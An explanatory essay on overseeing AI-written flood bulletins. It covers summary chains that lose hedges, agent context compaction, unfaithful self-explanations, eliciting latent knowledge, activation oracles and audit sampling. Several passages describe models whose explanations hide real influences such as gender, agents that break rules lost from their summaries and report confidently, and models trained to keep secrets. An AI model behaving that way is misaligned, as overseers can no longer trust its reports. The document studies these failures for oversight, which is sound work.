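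A river service can avoid the risk by counting ensemble runs to update the probability. Suppose an upstream gauge gives an unusually high reading, and a similar reading appears in 9 of the 12 runs that flood and 19 of the 38 that don't. Of the 28 runs that match the river so far, 9 flood, so the chance is now about 32%. Real systems weight runs by how closely they match instead of simply keeping or dropping them, but the new figure still comes from the ensemble and an editor can check it.

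### Summaries of summaries

A bulletin is often summarized again after it is issued. The council's assistant condenses it for the mayor, a news site condenses that summary, and a phone condenses the news story. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, imitated such a chain by having Gemini 3.0 Flash retell a 195-word news article 100 times, each time from the previous version. On average, about nine of the article's 26 details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 retellings.

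The place name always survived, and sums of money and quantities usually did, but half of the hedges were gone after one retelling and half of the percentages after one to three. By analogy, the town's name and the 4.0 m would outlast the 24%. The instruction encouraged these losses by asking the model to share "the important parts", and the text shrank to about 50 words. If the instruction had been to keep every figure, more of them would presumably have survived. In the follow-up tests, people rated the relayed texts as more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from the relayed texts.

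Ghafouri and Ferrara also passed along ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. All ten ended up sounding moderately confident. A 5% risk and a 95% risk could therefore end up described in much the same tone.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, compared the certainty of individual sentences. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased findings from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. An LLM judge made these comparisons. It agreed with the average human view better than a typical individual did, but people often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded surer. The two studies differ on what happens to confident texts, but they agree that tentative ones tend to become firmer. This matters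 for flood bulletins, which are usually tentative.

A number can also stay the same while its meaning changes. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One story originally described a lorry driver whose load wrote off a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus had received a $50,000 fine, and after 50 rounds it had received $50,000 in compensation. A check that only looks for "50,000" would pass all three versions.

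Lowering the temperature and giving stricter instructions help only partly. Mohamed and colleagues found that a temperature near zero kept the facts almost stable after the first two rounds. But Belem and colleagues found that always taking the most probable token changed the certainty of more sentences, mostly by raising it. Telling the models to preserve meaning and certainty and to add nothing reduced the share of altered paraphrases of scientific findings from 51% to 40%.

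AI agents routinely summarise their own summaries. An agent that works for hours builds up a log of instructions, actions and results. When the log gets too long, the software replaces it with a summary, a step called context compaction. Later, it compacts that summary along with whatever has happened since. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

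Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured the loss by planting 20 project rules in a long conversation, such as deploying only to data centres in the EU. Compaction left 91% of the rules after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three. The model kept working as confidently as before and broke the rules it had lost. Zahn and Chana are promoting their own way of storing facts, so they had a reason to look for a test that is hard for compaction.

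*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion: for two models with very long context windows, when compaction started made no meaningful difference to task performance. Both results can hold, because an agent can reopen its files to check its progress, but a rule that exists only in the conversation is lost once a summary omits it.

A weekly report on the river should therefore start from the stored forecasts, not from 168 hourly bulletins. The 20% action level, the figure given when a change was last reported, and the warning about frozen ground should be in a file that the program supplies each time.

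## Overseeing a system through its summaries

Suppose a regional duty officer is responsible for 200 river gauges. The officer doesn't have time to study the ensemble forecast for each one, so they read short bulletins written by one language model and open the data only when a bulletin gives them a reason to. If a bulletin omits a 24% chance of flooding, an editor comparing it with the ensemble can notice the omission, but the officer can't, because the bulletin looks the same as one about a safe river.

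Using one writer also changes how the errors are distributed. Suppose 200 people each wrote a bulletin and independently had a 2% chance of leaving out a warning. On a day when every gauge needed a warning, they would omit about four, and very rarely more than ten. A model with the same average error rate might make no mistakes for months, then omit the warning wherever the runs split into two groups. A single storm could cause that split across the whole region, so many bulletins would lack warnings on the day the officer most needs them.

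### Does expressing doubt make readers check?

Hedges could help if they prompted readers to look at the data. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024) with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two of these groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge. Everyone could also search the web.

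| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

People without the AI did best, probably because 93% of them did their own searches, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers. The AI was wrong half the time, so this isn't a fair test of AI search, but it shows how readily people skip searching when they are given an answer.

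Only the first-person hedge improved accuracy significantly. This is weak evidence for hedging in the first person, because the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or agreement. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), so the hedges may have made them more careful in general. Their willingness to use the system also fell, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale.

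Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They also relied on 68% of answers that began "I would answer it's", which expresses no level of confidence.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, calculated from token probabilities. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each was correct. Steyvers and colleagues scored both kinds of confidence by AUC, which is how often a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is chance). The models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78,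 but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the information about which answers to doubt did not reach them.

Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". A duty officer may therefore trust a long, well-written bulletin more than a short one with the same error.

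When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where the wording matched the model's confidence, people judged more accurately whether the model was right. They didn't answer the questions themselves any more accurately, probably because most of them lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. An officer who can open the ensemble is better placed than they were, because the officer can check a doubtful summary against it.

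Even if the text conveyed the model's confidence perfectly, many errors would go undetected. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* finds that models' confidence typically has an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. In its example, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the correct answers. Hedges help even less with omissions, because a bulletin that leaves out the flood has no sentence about it to hedge.

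### More detail, less checking

A service might try to solve this by showing where the doubt lies. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three levels of detail on 192 people, using the same kind of medical questions as Kim and colleagues. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each. A third saw every word shaded by its token probability, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

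Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% and didn't differ significantly between the groups. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The argument diagram reduced checking. People who saw it opened the answer's links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty. The exact size of the drop in link use is unclear, because the paper also gives rates of 12% after correct answers and 20% after wrong ones, which can't average to 32%.

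The three displays differed in format as well as detail, so the diagram itself may have reduced checking by looking thorough. Villavicencio and colleagues chose the scores to represent current practice, but they were often overconfident, and better scores might have helped. Still, a service shouldn't assume that adding uncertainty information to a bulletin will make readers more careful.

### Explanations that omit the real reason

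Overseers also read the explanations models give for their own decisions. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character, but never gender.

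Each explanation sounds reasonable, so finding the problem required changing the input, not just reading more explanations. Matton and colleagues turned this approach into a general measure of faithfulness. For each fact in a question, they estimate how much changing it shifts the model's answers, then count how often the explanations present it as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two. They found that newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also gave explanations that left out real influences on their answers.

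Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained two models with 8 billion parameters to explain their decisions more faithfully. They inserted a random word or a user's opinion into a question and checked whether the model's decision changed. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if the insertion had changed the decision, and for leaving it out otherwise. The correlation between an insertion's actual influence and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as high as 0.66.

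Models trained only to predict which insertions would change their decisions learned to do so, but still didn't mention the changes in their explanations. Training on one kind of insertion also helped little with the other, so a model that has learned to mention the effect of a stray word may still omit the effect of its user's opinion.

The same problem can affect AI agents. Someone who reads an agent's account of a night's work instead of its log will miss any action that the account leaves out. Few studies seem to have tested this directly, but the compaction experiment by Zahn and Chana suggests how it could happen. Their model broke rules that were missing from its own summary, so a report based on that summary couldn't have mentioned the violations. It is safer to have a program list the deleted files, sent messages and failed commands from the log, and let the model write only the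 text around that list.

A flood service can use the swap test by giving the writer the usual data with 12 flooding runs, then the same data with two. If the bulletin stays the same, its wording doesn't depend on the chance of a flood.

### Translating the system or imitating the reader

Swap tests work when people know what to change and what a correct text would contain. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a harder case, in which an AI guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it in place. The AI's internal calculation would have to include the tampering to predict the picture correctly, but a person who saw only the picture would be fooled.

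A river gauge can fail in a similar way. Suppose it measures the water level with a float, and debris is about to jam the float at 3.2 m. A model called the predictor uses rainfall, upstream levels and vibrations from the gauge to predict tonight's reading, and it correctly predicts 3.2 m. A second model, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal calculation and answers questions about it in plain language. The officer asks, "Will the river pass 4.0 m?"

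Christiano and colleagues picture both the predictor's calculation and a person's understanding as Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network has a node for each quantity and an arrow from each node to those that depend on it. The probability of any combination of values is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

where the parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to *x*ᵢ. In the predictor's network, the reading depends on both the river and the float. Suppose it gives an 80% chance of a flood and, independently, a 90% chance of a jam at 3.2 m. A reading below 4.0 m can then occur because there is no flood or because the float is stuck. Given such a reading, the chance of a flood is

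$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2} \approx 78\%$$

The officer's network has no node for a jammed float. In the network, a reading of 3.2 m means that the river is at 3.2 m, so the chance of a flood is zero.

The reporter could be faithful to the predictor by acting as a **direct translator**, which finds the part of the predictor's network that corresponds to a flood and reports 78%. It could instead act as a **human simulator**, which works out what the officer would conclude from the predicted reading and reports 0%.

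Training may not favour the translator, because people can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, such as when a float is working or obviously broken. Both kinds of reporter answer those questions correctly, so they score the same. If people sometimes make mistakes, the simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

### Proposed remedies

Christiano and colleagues look for a way to train the reporter so that it becomes the translator, whatever the predictor's network looks like. They propose a remedy, then try to describe a situation where it would fail. The table applies some of their proposals to the river.

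| Remedy | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| One person secretly jams the float and supplies the true answer | A simulator of the other people gets the answer wrong | A simulator that reasons better, but only with human concepts, gets it right |
| AI assistants teach people more about rivers and gauges | People can label harder cases | The predictor may learn things that would cost far more to teach |
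| Penalise complicated reporters | The simulator needs a whole model of a person | Translating a very large network can be more complicated still |
| Penalise slow reporters | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Imitating a person may be quick on the training questions |
| Compare answers about similar situations | The simulator reports a jam only when people could see it | The reporter may learn to give consistent false answers |

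These failures are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because a method that works on today's models might fail on much more capable ones. They considered the argument against consistency checks far from conclusive. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists. Someone who thinks capable predictors will use roughly human concepts has less reason to worry, because translation would then be simple and a reporter trained on easy questions might well answer hard ones honestly.

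*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on answers from evaluators with different levels of information, with each level marked. After training, the model is asked for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The proposal relies on evidence that models often have relevant information before they express it reliably. But the first objection in the table seems to apply here too. A reporter that imitates an extremely careful person would do well at every level of training but miss whatever no person could work out.

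### Putting internal states into words

Other researchers have trained reporters for real language models. These reporters read activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each token. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of a model to answer questions about another model's activations. They trained it on questions with known answers, such as what instructions the other model had received, whether a statement was true, or which words came next.

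They tested these "oracles" on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gives hints about a secret word but never writes it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that looks inside a model. In another, the secret was a hidden instruction, and the oracle scored 59% against 52% for the earlier technique. These are real advances, and training the oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 hours on one H100 chip. But an overseer relying on the oracle in the first test would still get the wrong word about four times in five.

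It is also hard to know where an oracle's answer comes from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from the text alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) finds signs that such models draw on their own knowledge instead of the activations they are meant to describe. The secret-word test helps because the word never appears in the text.

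An oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that it is absent from the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that had blind spots for particular concepts after further training, and distinguishes whether the activations contain information from whether an oracle can put it into words.

Oracles are usually copies of the model they describe. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests the idea that models have privileged access to their own internals and can therefore explain them better than other models can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) replies that a model handles activations in its own format more easily, which isn't introspection in the psychological sense. Under either explanation, an overseer should start with a copy of the model.

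*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need known answers. One model turns an activation into a description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The two are trained together to reduce the reconstruction error. On a scale where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is the score for always guessing the average activation, the systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

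The method helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model kept treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in other languages.

The descriptions also contain many false details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, in the system for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme fitted the text, compared with 28% of claims about people and other entities and 24% of claims about details.

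*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tested whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. The test compared two systems trained for a small model, Qwen2.5 7B. One started from sensible descriptions and the other from deliberately false ones. Their reconstruction scores were nearly equal, 0.70 and 0.68, although 99.3% of the second system's claims were implausible. Even in the first system, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the final stage of training.

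One likely reason is that both systems usually quoted the last token of the text correctly, and that token contributes most of the reconstruction. Another is that the two models share a private code, in which a false statement gives the second model a lot of information because the first produces it only in certain situations.

This was a small model with little training data, and Anthropic's larger system produced far more plausible claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, because those are more often true, and confirm them with other methods. Used this way, the descriptions can suggest what to investigate, but they aren't reliable enough to replace the investigation.

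### Safeguards and what they cost

The duty officer has an easier task than someone overseeing an opaque predictor, because people can read and count the 50 peaks at each gauge. The safeguards should make use of this.

Alarms should come from the data. A program can phone the officer whenever the chance of flooding rises above a town's action level or a gauge stops transmitting, whatever the bulletin contains. The drawbacks are false alarms and the work of choosing a level for each of the 200 gauges. An alarm also can't detect a jammed float if the forecast relies on that gauge, though a second gauge nearby would help. Christiano and colleagues don't consider extra sensors sufficient for their vault, because a capable AI might find plans that fool all of them, but that concern doesn't apply to a river.

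The program should also print the key numbers from the list of required contents beside each bulletin, with the time of the last reading. Adding them requires almost no effort, but they take up space on the page, and readers may glance at them and feel that they have checked the forecast. The service should test a layout by deliberately making the text and numbers conflict and counting how many officers notice.

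A second language model can write its own bulletin from the same data, without seeing the first. If each model omits 2% of warnings and their errors are independent, both omit the same warning only 0.04% of the time. If half of each model's omissions are shared, that rises to about 1%, which is half the rate for one model alone. Shared omissions are likely because models learn from similar texts, so the second model should come from a different developer. The service pays for two bulletins and for someone to resolve the disagreements.

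The remaining safeguard is to compare randomly chosen bulletins with the raw data. Unlike an alarm, this can reveal kinds of error that nobody anticipated. The main drawback is the staff time it takes.

### How many bulletins to check

Suppose that 2% of all bulletins hide a warning. One random check misses the problem 98% of the time, and *n* checks all miss it with probability 0.98ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden warning, the service needs

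$$1 - 0.98^n \ge 0.95, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

or 149 checks. At 15 minutes each, they take about 37 hours.

The calculation assumes that the service picks bulletins at random from a very large number, that the 2% rate stays constant, and that the checker recognises every hidden warning. Changing these assumptions changes the answer:

| Situation | Checks needed |
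|---|---|
| 2% of bulletins hide a warning | 149 |
| The same, but the checker overlooks one hidden warning in five | 186 |
| 0.5% of bulletins hide a warning | 598 |
| Exactly 200 bulletins, of which four hide a warning | 105 |

An LLM judge could make the checks cheaper, but any bias it has would affect which errors it misses.

The number of checks needed also depends on what the 2% is a share of. Suppose only 5% of bulletins should contain a warning, and the writer hides 2% of those warnings. Then 0.1% of all bulletins have a hidden warning, and the service would need 2,995 random checks. But a program can use the data to find the forecasts that call for a warning. If the service samples only from their bulletins, it again needs 149 checks. It should still check some of the other bulletins, because the program can find only the kinds of warnings that somebody has defined.

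Even if none of the 149 checks finds a hidden warning, some may still exist. A rate above 2% would be unlikely, but with 200 bulletins a day, a 2% rate would mean four hidden warnings a day.

An audit can also miss errors that cluster. If the language model makes mistakes only when the runs split into two groups, 149 checks during a dry summer will probably find none. The service should keep sampling throughout the year and add extra checks during storms. At five random checks a day, it reaches 149 in 30 days. It has to restart the count whenever it changes the language model or the prompt.
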